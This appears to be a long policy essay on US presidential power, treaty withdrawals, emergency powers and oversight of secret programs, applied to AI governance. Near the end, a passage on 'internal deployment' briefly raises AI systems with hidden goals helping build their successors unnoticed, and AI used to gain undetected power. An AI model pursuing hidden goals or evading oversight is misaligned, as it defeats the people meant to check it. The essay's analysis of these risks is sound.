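The United States has followed much of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea for over forty years without joining it. But following the navigation rules requires little sacrifice, because its navy benefits more than any other from free passage and its coastal zone is among the largest in the world. The mining rules are a harder test because they stop countries from simply taking valuable minerals outside their own waters. In April 2025, Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for American companies to mine the international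 seabed under a 1980 US law, without approval from the international authority that the convention created. The United States can argue that it never accepted that authority, but other countries had rewritten the mining rules partly to suit it, and it still did not join.

Voluntary compliance can also end without notice. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT II treaty to limit nuclear weapons in 1979. The Senate never approved it, but the United States stayed within its main limits until November 1986, when the Reagan administration exceeded them.

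### How a president leaves an agreement

The United States can make an international commitment in several ways, which differ in who approves it and whether it is legally binding.

| Form | Who approves it | Binding in international law? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president and two-thirds of the senators voting | Yes | UN climate convention, 1992 |
| Agreement approved by Congress | The president and a majority of both houses | Yes | Membership of the World Health Organization, 1948 |
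| Executive agreement without a new vote | The president, using existing powers | Yes | Paris Agreement on climate, 2016 |
| Political commitment | The president | No | Iran nuclear deal, 2015 |

Treaties are the hardest international commitments to approve, but the Constitution does not say who can end one. In 1978 President Carter decided, without asking the Senate, to end the American defense treaty with Taiwan. Senator Barry Goldwater sued, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case in 1979 without settling whether a president could do this. Presidents have since left several treaties on their own, including the one that limited missile defenses, which George W. Bush left in 2002.

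Congress has tried to protect at least one treaty. A law passed in December 2023, which no president has tested, forbids the president to withdraw from NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or a new act of Congress.

The form of an agreement still matters in other ways. Many treaties require notice before withdrawal, often six months or a year, which gives other countries time to prepare. If Congress has passed laws to carry out a treaty, those laws stay in force until Congress repeals them. A president can drop a political commitment without giving notice or breaking international law.

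### In, out and in again

The Iran deal was a political commitment because President Obama had no chance of getting two-thirds of the Senate to approve it. In March 2015, during the talks, 47 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke such a deal "with the stroke of a pen". Trump did so in 2018. Iran had clear warning, which makes the American withdrawal less of a betrayal. The episode also shows how little a president can offer without help from the opposing party.

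The United States has joined and left the Paris Agreement twice. Obama joined in 2016, Trump left in November 2020, Biden rejoined in February 2021, and Trump left again in January 2026. Trump also gave notice in 2020 that the United States would leave the WHO. Biden canceled the notice before it took effect, and Trump gave notice again on his first day back in office. When Congress approved American membership in 1948, it reserved the right to leave after a year's notice but required the United States to pay what it owed for the current financial year. The United States left in January 2026 with about $260 million in dues unpaid.

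By contrast, the United States broke no promise when New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. The treaty capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads. It allowed only one extension, which Biden and Putin had already used, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. But Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same, and Trump called for a new treaty instead of formally accepting.

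On January 7, 2026, Trump ordered the government to leave 66 international organizations. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026), 31 of them were UN bodies, and all 66 worked against American interests. IBFD's *United States Orders Withdrawal from 66 International Entities* explains that, for the UN bodies, leaving means the United States stops participating or providing funding. Many of the 66 were small and technical, so the decision was less important than it would seem from the number alone.

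Some of the 66 were important, though. Columbia Law School's *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations* lists the UN climate convention of 1992, which the Senate had approved, and the panel of scientists that assesses climate research. They also included the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of mostly democratic governments that the United States had helped to found and that opposes repression on the internet. Amodei wants the members of his AI coalition to make a similar commitment.

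A US withdrawal from the climate convention could last longer than its withdrawal from the Paris Agreement did. Only members of the convention can join the Paris Agreement, so a future president would have to rejoin the convention first. Lawyers disagree about whether the Senate's 1992 vote to approve the convention would still count. If it would not, a president could have withdrawn without the Senate's approval, but rejoining would take 67 votes with every senator voting.

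### Two reversals in AI policy

American AI policy has changed just as quickly. In October 2023, Biden issued an executive order that required companies training the largest AI models to report their plans and safety test results to the government. Trump revoked it within hours of taking office on January 20, 2025. Three days later, he ordered officials to review everything the government had done under Biden's order and remove obstacles to American AI dominance.

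The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued a week before it left office, had more direct effects on other countries. It let eighteen close allies buy advanced American AI chips almost freely, let countries under American arms embargoes buy hardly any, and set limits for most of the world, including Poland, Portugal, Switzerland, Israel and India. Some of those five complained.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Poland and India were probably better off without it, but governments that had begun planning data centers around the rule had to start again. In November 2026, the United States introduced new licensing requirements for chips going to Brazil and several Southeast Asian countries.

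Revoking the executive order and the Diffusion Rule broke no agreement, because neither was a promise to another government. But the revocations show how quickly an AI policy can disappear if it depends on the president alone. An American commitment to share AI for ten years would have to survive at least two presidential elections.

### Are democracies better at keeping promises?

The recent American record might be unusual, so it helps to compare many countries over a longer time. Some political scientists think democracies make especially reliable partners. Lisa Martin argued in *Democratic Commitments* (2000) that promises are more credible when legislatures help to make them. A legislature that took part in negotiations is more likely to pass the laws and funding an agreement needs, and foreigners can see in advance whether it objects. Charles Lipson added in *Reliable Partners* (2003)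 that open debate makes it hard for democracies to hide an intention to cheat, and that their orderly changes of government let commitments outlast the leaders who made them.

Estimates of how reliable allies are in wartime depend heavily on how scholars count. An early study found that only 27% of allies fought alongside each other. In 2000, Brett Ashley Leeds and two colleagues read each treaty to see what it had promised, and found that allies kept their promises about three-quarters of the time. In "Alliance Reliability in Times of War" (2003), Leeds found that democracies were less likely than other countries to break alliance treaties.

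Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch reached the opposite conclusion in "Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies" (2004). They argued that majorities in a democracy keep changing, so a later government may have no interest in honoring an earlier one's commitments. Voters who enjoy an alliance's protection in peacetime may also refuse to fight for an ally later. Their data suggested that democracies were less likely than other states to help their allies in a war.

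Leeds's method is better for judging whether a country keeps its word, because an ally that stays out of a war its treaty did not cover has broken no promise. Gartzke and Gleditsch's result matters more to a country that needs help and gets none, whatever the treaty says. But Leeds also found that major powers were more likely than weaker countries to break their promises, and that violations were more common after a country's power or political institutions had changed. A United States with a commanding AI lead would be a major power whose power had changed greatly, so these findings are less encouraging here than her general result about democracies.

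Much of Leeds's evidence also comes from alliances before 1945, when no single democracy dominated the world. Rachel Myrick argues in *Polarization and International Politics* (2025) that extreme partisanship weakens the advantages democracies have had in making commitments. Lipson's argument relies on new leaders accepting most of their predecessors' agreements. If each party treats the other's agreements as mistakes to correct, regular elections make promises less reliable.

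This risk adds up quickly. The White House changed parties in six of the nine presidential elections from 1992 to 2024. If a new party in power dropped a given promise 30% of the time, a figure chosen only for illustration, the promise would have a 20% chance of being dropped at any one election (two-thirds of 30%) and about a 51% chance of surviving three (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). A promise that both parties support would be much more likely to last, as NATO has for more than 75 years. The risk of a change in party is the strongest practical reason for other countries to follow Martin's advice and insist that Congress approve any major agreement on AI, even though a president might still be able to leave it.

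The same elections also let Americans undo harmful policies. Two days after taking office in 2009, Obama banned the brutal interrogation methods that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had used on terrorism suspects. Biden rejoined the Paris Agreement, kept the United States in the WHO and ended the first sanctions on ICC officials. Leaders in Beijing rarely face a successor who won office by promising to reverse their policies. A country harmed by an American AI policy could reasonably hope that the policy would last only four or eight years.

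That is an advantage over a dictatorship if American elections remain competitive and the damage is reversible. The next president could lift the sanctions on the ICC in a day in January 2029, but that would not restore the court if it had already run out of money or lost many of its members.

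## How much can a president do alone in the name of national security?

President Trump sanctioned the International Criminal Court without a vote in Congress by first declaring its efforts to prosecute Americans and citizens of certain allies a national emergency. Congress has given presidents many powers to act alone in the name of national security, and some of those powers could apply to AI companies.

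### What a declaration unlocks

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 does not define an emergency, and it does not itself give the president any powers. The powers come from other laws, which he names in a published emergency declaration. The Brennan Center, a liberal legal institute at New York University, has found 137 powers that a president may gain this way, and 13 more that require a declaration by Congress. Some are minor, such as waiving rules on dumping garbage at sea. Others would let him take over communications within the United States or freeze Americans' bank accounts.

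An emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, which he can do as often as he likes. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* put the number in force at 48, though the number changes as presidents declare new emergencies and let old ones lapse. One dates from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979.

Most of these emergencies rely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), the law behind most American sanctions. The president must identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from abroad, and can then block almost any transaction involving property in which a foreigner has an interest. The Trump administration has argued that courts cannot review whether such an emergency is real.

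### Why Congress can rarely end one

The 1976 act let the two houses of Congress end an emergency by a resolution that the president could not veto. But in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a deportation case, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a bill and sending it to the president. Congress amended the act in 1985 so that ending an emergency takes a law. If the president vetoes it, Congress needs two-thirds of each house to override him, so he can keep an emergency going with the support of 34 senators.

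In 2019, Trump used an emergency declaration to spend more on a border wall than Congress had approved. He wanted $5.7 billion for a wall on the Mexican border, and Congress gave him $1.375 billion for barriers. On February 15 he signed that budget and declared the emergency, which let him use $3.6 billion meant for other military construction. He took more money under laws that required no emergency. Goitein (2025) stresses in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* that Congress had repeatedly refused him these funds.

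The House voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency and the Senate agreed by 59 to 41, with twelve Republicans in favor. Trump vetoed the resolution. The House then voted 248 to 181 to override the veto, 38 votes short of the two-thirds required. Congress tried again that autumn and failed. The emergency lasted until President Biden ended it on his first day in office.

### Going to war

The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, which it last did in 1942. Congress tried to regain some control over undeclared wars with the War Powers Resolution of 1973, which it passed over President Nixon's veto. Under it, a president who sends forces into hostilities must tell Congress within 48 hours and withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress approves, with up to 30 more days if they need that long to leave safely. The resolution also let Congress order a withdrawal without the president's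 signature, but most lawyers think *Chadha* made that part invalid.

Presidents have read the time limit narrowly. When the bombing of Libya passed 60 days in 2011, President Obama's lawyers argued that it did not amount to "hostilities", partly because American forces faced little risk of casualties. By that reasoning, a president could fight a long war with AI-controlled drones without the time limit ever applying.

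Congress can also approve force in terms that last for decades. Its September 2001 authorization covers whoever the president determines planned or aided the September 11 attacks, or harbored those who did. It has no end date and names no countries. Four presidents have used it, including against groups that did not exist in 2001, such as al-Shabaab in Somalia, on the grounds that they were associated with al-Qaeda.

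Congress had not authorized the attacks on Venezuela and Iran in 2026. Opponents brought resolutions to stop further military action, and the early votes went as follows:

| Vote in 2026 | For limiting the president | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Senate on Venezuela, January 8 | 52 | 47 |
| Senate on Venezuela, January 14 | 50 | 51 |
| House on Venezuela, January 22 | 215 | 215 |
| Senate on Iran, March 4 | 47 | 53 |
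| House on Iran, March 5 | 212 | 219 |

The January 8 vote only allowed the Senate to take up the resolution. Two Republicans then changed sides after the administration assured them it had no troops in Venezuela, and Vice President JD Vance broke the tie. Republican leaders argued that there were no current hostilities for Congress to end. The House resolution failed on a tied vote.

The closeness of these votes suggests that the president's party decided them more than the law did. Even if the measures had passed, the president could have vetoed them, as Trump did in 2020 after both houses passed a resolution against war with Iran.

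Congress has a stronger check in its control of money, because a president needs both houses to pass a budget. The House used that power to end military aid to the Contras in 1988. Cutting off money works slowly, though, and a president can begin a war with forces and weapons Congress has already paid for.

### What the courts have stopped

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that neither the Constitution nor any law allowed this, and Truman returned the mills.

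Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion became the usual guide to presidential power. A president's power is strongest when Congress has authorized what he does and weakest when he goes against its wishes. If Congress has been silent, the extent of his power is uncertain. Old emergency laws are useful to presidents because a lawyer who finds a suitable phrase in one can claim that Congress has already agreed.

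In 2025, Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs and the trade deficit, then used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to impose tariffs on imports from nearly every country. No president had used the law for tariffs before. The rate on most Chinese goods reached 145% at one point.

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (February 2026), the Supreme Court held by six to three that a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them. Chief Justice John Roberts repeated Jackson's warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies", in a part of his opinion that only two other justices joined. Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued in dissent that governments have always used tariffs to regulate trade, and that Congress may give presidents more freedom in foreign affairs.

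The ruling shows that courts can stop a president on a matter he cares about, even when six of the nine justices are Republican appointees. But it came a year after the first tariffs, and by then the government had collected over $200 billion, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Media Roundup*. Trump then announced new tariffs under a 1974 trade law, which allows tariffs of up to 15% for 150 days. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) notes that his own lawyers had told a court that this law had no obvious application to trade deficits.

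The Court also left the president's power to impose sanctions intact. A president cannot use IEEPA to put a 10% tax on a foreign company's goods, but he can still forbid Americans to deal with that company at all. For countries that depend on American AI, being cut off would be a much greater danger than being taxed.

A president who breaks the law has also had less to fear personally since *Trump v. United States* (2024). The Supreme Court ruled, again by six to three, that a former president has absolute immunity from prosecution for using his core constitutional powers, such as granting pardons. He has at least presumptive immunity for his other official acts and none for private ones. Courts may not consider his motives when deciding whether an act was official. Roberts argued that a president who feared prosecution by his successors would be too cautious to do the job. Justice Sonia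 Sotomayor warned in dissent that the ruling would protect a president who ordered the military to assassinate a rival.

Presidential immunity does not make an order legal, so courts can still block it. It also does not protect the officials who carry out the order, which gives them a reason to refuse. But the president could promise to pardon them for any federal crimes.

### Which powers reach AI

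The president can already use several laws against AI companies or their foreign customers:

| Law | When a president can use it | What it could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act of 1950 | When he judges it necessary for national defense | Priority use of models and data centers; reports on how companies train and test models |
| IEEPA | After declaring an emergency over a foreign threat | Foreigners' use of American models and computing power; data going abroad |
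| Communications Act of 1934 | For wired networks, after proclaiming war or a threat of war | Networks that connect users to models |
| Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | At any time, through the Commerce Department | Chips and models going abroad, and perhaps remote access to them |

The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models used export law, so it needed no emergency at all.

The Defense Production Act gives the president the most direct power over domestic companies. Its least controversial use is to put government orders ahead of other customers'. The president can also use it to make companies accept contracts and to control how they distribute materials, services and facilities. In principle, he could reserve a large part of a data center for the Pentagon. Biden's 2023 order on AI relied on a milder section that lets the government collect information from companies.

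In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which would not let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes two demands Hegseth might have made. If the Pentagon wanted the existing model without Anthropic's contractual restrictions, the act's broad language on allocation arguably favored the government. If it wanted Anthropic to retrain the model without its safeguards, it would be demanding a new product, which the act does not clearly allow. Forced retraining might also violate the company's freedom of speech.

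No court had to decide, because when the deadline passed, Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" instead of using the act. But Rozenshtein notes that a threat can work without a legal victory if companies believe it, and other AI companies had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms. The act expires unless Congress renews it, and Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using it this way would destroy bipartisan support for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026).

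IEEPA is more useful against foreigners. The Justice Department already uses it to restrict bulk transfers of Americans' personal data to China, Russia and four other countries. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report any who trained powerful AI models.

The law does not let presidents block the exchange of "informational materials" such as books and films, an exemption that could protect some AI users. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on it to stop Trump from banning the Chinese-owned video app TikTok. A company could argue that a model's answers, or even the model itself, are informational materials, but the government would reply that a program that can write cyberattacks is nothing like a film.

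The reach of the Communications Act is the hardest to predict. After proclaiming a threat of war, a president can close wired communication facilities or put them under government control. Congress wrote that provision during the Second World War, and no court has decided whether it covers the internet or a data center.

### Do crisis powers shrink again?

The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that government power works like a ratchet, growing in each crisis and then shrinking, but not to its earlier level, because the crisis leaves behind new agencies, new interests and a public that has grown used to them. In *The Imperial Presidency* (1973), the historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr. described how presidents used claims of national security to take control of war from Congress over a series of foreign crises. Nixon then used the same claims against his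 opponents at home.

In the tariff case, Justice Neil Gorsuch described one reason presidents tend to keep the powers they gain. Once a court reads a vague law as giving presidents a power, Congress needs a new law to take it back, and any president who likes the power will veto that law.

Congress passed the Defense Production Act for the Korean War and later extended it to natural disasters and terrorism. Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act* that presidents of both parties have turned it into a general tool for subsidizing favored industries. In October 2026, after the Iran war pushed up fuel prices, Trump announced $150 million under the act to expand American refining. CBS News reported in *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* that the United States already produced more gasoline and diesel than it used.

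The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue in *Terror in the Balance* (2007) that courts and legislatures are right to defer to the president in an emergency, because they are too slow and know too little to manage it themselves. They also doubt the ratchet theory, which holds that each crisis permanently reduces liberty. If it were true, Americans should have become steadily less free, but they have far more civil liberties today than in 1942, when the government began interning about 120,000 people of Japanese descent. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they add that politics restrains presidents more than law does. A president needs the public to believe him, so he may accept outside scrutiny to prove that his motives are good.

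Presidents and Congress have given up some powers. The government dropped most wartime price controls soon after the Second World War. The journalist Becky Little recounts that in 1973 a Senate committee found four old emergencies still in force, including one President Roosevelt declared over the banks in 1933. The National Emergencies Act later ended all four, she writes. Biden signed a resolution ending the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023. In December 2025 Congress repealed its 1991 and 2002 authorizations for war with Iraq, and Trump signed the repeal.

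These examples refute the strongest form of the ratchet claim, that presidents never lose a power once they gain it. But the recent ones took little power from the president. Biden had already planned to end the COVID-19 emergency a month later, and the Iraq authorizations were out of date. Presidents have since declared dozens more emergencies under the law that ended four in the 1970s, although many of these impose narrow sanctions that both parties support.

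Reformers on the left and right want emergencies to end unless Congress votes to continue them. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *The Constitution and Emergencies* proposes a two-year limit on any emergency a president declares. A bill that Republican Senator Mike Lee introduced in 2019 would have ended emergencies after 30 days unless Congress approved them. Under that rule, the border wall emergency would have ended within weeks, since majorities in both houses opposed it. But Lee's bill exempted emergencies that rely only on IEEPA, so presidents would have been just as free to block transactions with foreigners.

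## Can Congress and the courts oversee secret programs?

Congress can only vote against a program it knows about. It could vote against the border wall emergency because presidents have to publish emergency declarations. A government with a large AI lead would have good reasons to keep much of its AI work secret, and the public would then depend on a few people with security clearances to find out what the work was for.

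### Who gets to know

Each house of Congress has a committee that oversees the intelligence agencies. By law, the president must keep both committees "fully and currently informed". For the most sensitive covert operations, he can brief only the "Gang of Eight", which consists of the two party leaders in each house and the senior member of each party on each committee. These eight members generally cannot bring staff or consult colleagues.

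The armed forces also run "special access programs", which are closed even to most people with top-secret clearance. The defense secretary can waive the usual reports to Congress on such a program and inform only the senior members of the defense committees.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, made up of eleven federal judges, rules on government requests to conduct surveillance to gather foreign intelligence. It usually hears only from the government's lawyers, though since 2015 the judges have been able to appoint outside experts to raise objections. Inspectors general inside the agencies investigate abuses and report to their agency's head and to Congress.

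All these overseers get most of their information from the agencies they oversee.

### How secret programs came out

Congress paid about $2 billion for the Manhattan Project, but most members didn't know it. The War Department hid the money in general army budgets and told only a few congressional leaders, starting in 1944. Soviet spies knew about the bomb before most members of Congress did. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating wartime waste, agreed in 1943 to stop asking about the project's factories. He did not get a full account until after he became president.

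The other programs in the table spied on Americans, experimented on them or tried to disrupt their political groups.

| Program | Began | Exposed | Years hidden | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | Truman announced it after Hiroshima |
| SHAMROCK (copying international telegrams) | 1945 | 1975 | 30 | Senate investigators and the press |
| MKUltra (CIA drug and mind-control experiments) | 1953 | 1975 | 22 | A presidential commission, then Senate investigators |
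| COINTELPRO (FBI campaign against political groups) | 1956 | 1971 | 15 | Burglars |
| Warrantless surveillance | 2001 | 2005 | 4 | Officials who talked to the *New York Times* |
| Bulk telephone records | 2001 | 2013 | 12 | Edward Snowden, a contractor |

Burglars and leakers exposed three of the five programs that targeted or swept in Americans. The burglars were antiwar activists who broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, in March 1971 and mailed its files to newspapers. Official investigators exposed the other two, SHAMROCK and MKUltra, but they were investigating only because the journalist Seymour Hersh had reported in December 1974 that the CIA was spying on Americans who opposed the Vietnam War. In 2006, *USA Today* described the collection of telephone records, seven years before Snowden provided proof.

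This count leaves out anything overseers stopped quietly, so it understates their effect. The CIA's own inspector general criticized MKUltra in 1963, and the agency soon stopped drugging people without their knowledge, though the public didn't learn of the program for another 12 years. In 1983 the Reagan administration reportedly dropped a plan to overthrow the government of Suriname after the intelligence committees objected. But the table also leaves out programs that are still secret.

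### What the Church Committee changed

In January 1975, the Senate responded to Hersh's report by setting up a committee under Frank Church, an Idaho Democrat. The committee found that the CIA had opened nearly a quarter of a million letters and plotted to kill Fidel Castro. Three telegraph companies had given the government copies of millions of telegrams. The FBI had bugged Martin Luther King Jr.'s hotel rooms and sent him a recording with a letter that he took as a suggestion to kill himself.

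Presidents of both parties had used the agencies in this way, and Congress had rarely asked questions. One senator responsible for overseeing the CIA said in 1956 that there were things he would rather not know.

The two permanent intelligence committees date from this period. President Ford banned political assassination in 1976. Two years later, Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which created the surveillance court and required its approval for wiretaps on suspected spies inside the United States.

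President George W. Bush bypassed that court in October 2001, when he let the National Security Agency (NSA) monitor some Americans' international calls and emails without warrants. His administration did tell the court's presiding judge and a few members of Congress. After a 2003 briefing, Senator Jay Rockefeller, the top Democrat on the Senate committee, complained in a handwritten letter to Vice President Dick Cheney that he could not evaluate the program without his staff or technical advice. He locked a copy of the letter away. The program continued, and Congress later made much of it legal.

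The surveillance court had repeatedly approved the telephone records program since 2006, accepting the government's argument that the records of nearly all Americans' calls were "relevant" to terrorism investigations. At a public hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no. Wyden knew this was false, but secrecy rules kept him from saying so. The public learned the truth from Snowden three months later, and Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

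### When the CIA searched its overseers' computers

The longest fight under the reformed system was over torture. After the September 11 attacks, the CIA held at least 119 people in secret prisons and used methods such as waterboarding on some of them. It briefed the committees' leaders in 2002 but did not tell the other members until September 2006, hours before Bush told the public. By then the *Washington Post* had reported that the prisons existed.

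In 2005 the CIA destroyed videotapes of interrogations. When the press revealed this two years later, the Senate committee began looking into the program, and in 2009 it voted 14 to 1 for a full investigation. The CIA made the committee's staff work in a building it controlled, on computers it provided. The staff reviewed more than six million pages over several years, and at one point the CIA removed about 900 documents it had already given them.

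The staff also found an internal CIA review that seemed to support their harshest conclusions. In January 2014, CIA employees searched the staff's side of the computer network to find out how the staff had obtained the review. The CIA's acting general counsel, who had himself worked on the interrogation program, asked the Justice Department to consider whether the staff had committed a crime.

Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, accused the CIA of violating the separation of powers. The CIA's director, John Brennan, denied that his agency had hacked the Senate. The CIA's inspector general then found that five agency employees had improperly accessed the committee's files and that the CIA's accusation against the committee's staff had no factual basis. Brennan apologized, but a panel he appointed cleared all five employees, and the Justice Department prosecuted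 nobody.

The committee published a summary of about 500 pages in December 2014. It concluded that the harsh methods were not an effective way to get intelligence and that the CIA had misled the White House, the Justice Department and Congress about them. At least 26 of the prisoners did not meet the CIA's own standards for detention. The CIA admitted to serious mistakes but denied systematically misleading anyone and said the program had produced useful intelligence. The full report of some 6,700 pages is still secret.

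President Obama had ended the program in 2009, and Congress put limits on interrogation into law in 2015. The committee therefore did its job, but the public waited 12 years for a detailed account. The agency also searched its overseers' files and faced no penalty beyond having to apologize.

### The overseers in late 2026

An inspector general confirmed the search of the committee's computers, but presidents can fire inspectors general. In January 2025, President Trump fired about 17 of them in one night, including the Pentagon's. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and he gave neither. In September, a judge ruled the firings illegal but did not reinstate anyone, because Trump could give notice and fire them again.

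In January 2025 Trump also removed three Democrats from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, as Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) describes. Congress created this independent agency to check that counterterrorism programs respect people's rights. In 2014 the board reported that it had found no terrorism investigation in which the bulk telephone records made a concrete difference. The firings left the board with one member, short of the three it needs for a quorum, according to the privacy group EPIC (2025).

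Two of the fired members sued and won in May 2025, but the D.C. Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, suspended that ruling in July. It then waited for the Supreme Court to decide *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about firing members of the Federal Trade Commission. Townhall's *Federal Court Block Trump Administration DEI Firings* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court let presidents remove the heads of independent agencies at will. *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the two members' lawyer was still arguing that Congress had meant this board to be independent.

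The board's staff kept working and in spring 2026 reported on Section 702, the most important current surveillance law. Since 2008 it has let agencies collect foreigners' communications from American phone, email and cloud companies without a warrant for each person. The agencies also pick up messages from Americans in touch with those foreigners, and the FBI can search for those messages.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) argues that the staff's findings strongly support renewing the law. After Congress tightened the rules, FBI searches for information on Americans fell from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025. Of these searches, 98.5% complied with the rules, which implies about 110 violations in 2025.

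But the FBI can count only the searches it records. In a secret ruling on March 17, 2026, the surveillance court objected to filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the required approvals and records, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* argues that these searches could escape the audits and the annual count. The government now records uses of the FBI's filter as searches. The law required the government to publish the ruling or a summary by September 13, but it had published neither by late October.

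### A law that expired without stopping anything

Congress gave Section 702 an expiry date, so the law ends unless majorities in both houses renew it. That gives lawmakers more leverage than they have over emergency powers.

On April 30, 2026, Congress extended the surveillance law by six weeks. Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a housing official with no intelligence background, as acting director of national intelligence, and Democrats refused to renew the law while he held the post. The House rejected another short extension 218 to 198, and the law expired on June 12. Congress had not missed the deadline in nearly two decades (Shutt, *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves*).

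The surveillance continued after the law lapsed because the March ruling that criticized the filters had also approved another year of collection, and the law lets collection continue until such an approval expires. Jay Clayton, the new intelligence director, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. Refusing to renew the law therefore has little effect until March 17, 2027.

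The top Democrats on both intelligence committees wanted to renew FISA Section 702 before the new Congress met, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026). Wyden and others wanted a warrant requirement first. Whether the renewal would go into the annual defense bill was still undecided in mid-November, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

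Both sides were arguing about Americans' messages, and neither proposed requiring warrants to spy on foreigners abroad. Those foreigners may include many users of American AI, since the law applies to cloud companies. Europeans had relied on the oversight board for some protection. Travis LeBlanc, one of its fired members, told Just Security that the board's independent reports were a substantial part of the assurances behind the agreement that lets companies send Europeans' data to the United States.

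### What defenders can say

The American system exposed and ended most of the abuses in the table, though often late. Senators published evidence against their own country's spies, newspapers printed secrets without the government shutting them down, and Congress changed the law. Nobody in China could run an equivalent of the Church Committee. The two programs that began in 2001 stayed hidden for less time than SHAMROCK, MKUltra or COINTELPRO, although leakers deserve much of the credit.

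Some secrecy is also necessary. In 1974 the CIA raised part of a sunken Soviet submarine from the Pacific, but had to abandon a second attempt after the press revealed the operation. According to NEPM's *Why Congress is fighting over a central tool of American surveillance* (2026), Stewart Baker, a former top lawyer at the NSA, told Congress that Section 702 had helped disrupt terrorist attacks and detect Chinese hackers in a network used by an American transportation hub. These operations would probably have failed if the agencies had described them in advance.

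These are good reasons to hide sources and methods from the public, but they don't justify telling a senator about a program while denying him the expert help he needs to understand it.

### AI that never leaves the building

Intelligence oversight covers what government agencies do, so it gives Congress no regular reports on what an AI company does with a model it keeps to itself. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) call this "internal deployment" in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, meaning that only the organization that developed a system can use it. They expect the most advanced systems to be deployed internally first, and some may never be released. A company whose best model speeds up its own research could extend its lead by keeping the model from competitors.

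They examine two dangers. An AI system with hidden goals could help build its successors without anyone noticing. A company could also use its AI systems to gain so much power, undetected, that it disrupted democratic government.

Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 existing and proposed laws in the United States and the European Union. Most of them could cover internal use, but only if a court or regulator interpreted the word "deploy" to include it. California went further in September 2025 with a law that requires large AI developers to send state officials summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use.

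Stix and colleagues want companies to restrict who can use these systems, set up a board to supervise them, and tell selected government agencies what the systems can do. Companies could offer that information in return for energy and better security. This would help the government check the companies, but it would do much less to check the government, because the agencies receiving the information would answer to the president and might want to use the same systems in secret.

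If an agency did so under a special access program, a handful of legislators might be the only outsiders who knew. Rockefeller's problem would be worse for them, because nobody can judge from a briefing whether an AI system has hidden goals or whom it could be used against. They would need experts with clearances who could test the system themselves. The CIA investigation took more than five years from the committee's vote to the published summary, far longer than a generation of AI models lasts, so investigations of AI programs would also have to move much faster.

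Leaks might become rarer too. SHAMROCK needed telegraph companies to supply the messages and people to read them, and Snowden was one of many contractors with access to NSA systems. If AI did most of this work, fewer people would know enough to object. AI could help overseers by searching millions of pages in days, but only if the agencies gave them complete records and a computer the agencies could not search.

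Congress could require agencies to report any use of a model more capable than those on the market, and it could make their permission to use such models expire unless Congress renewed it. To avoid repeating what happened with Section 702, it would have to ensure that agencies stopped using the models once the permission expired.

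## What happens when the state and the AI companies depend on each other?

Secret surveillance programs such as SHAMROCK have often needed help from companies, and an agency that wants the best AI models today has to get them from a private lab. The lab can refuse, which gives it some power to restrain the government. But the lab and the government can also do each other favors that harm everyone else.

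### Eisenhower's two warnings

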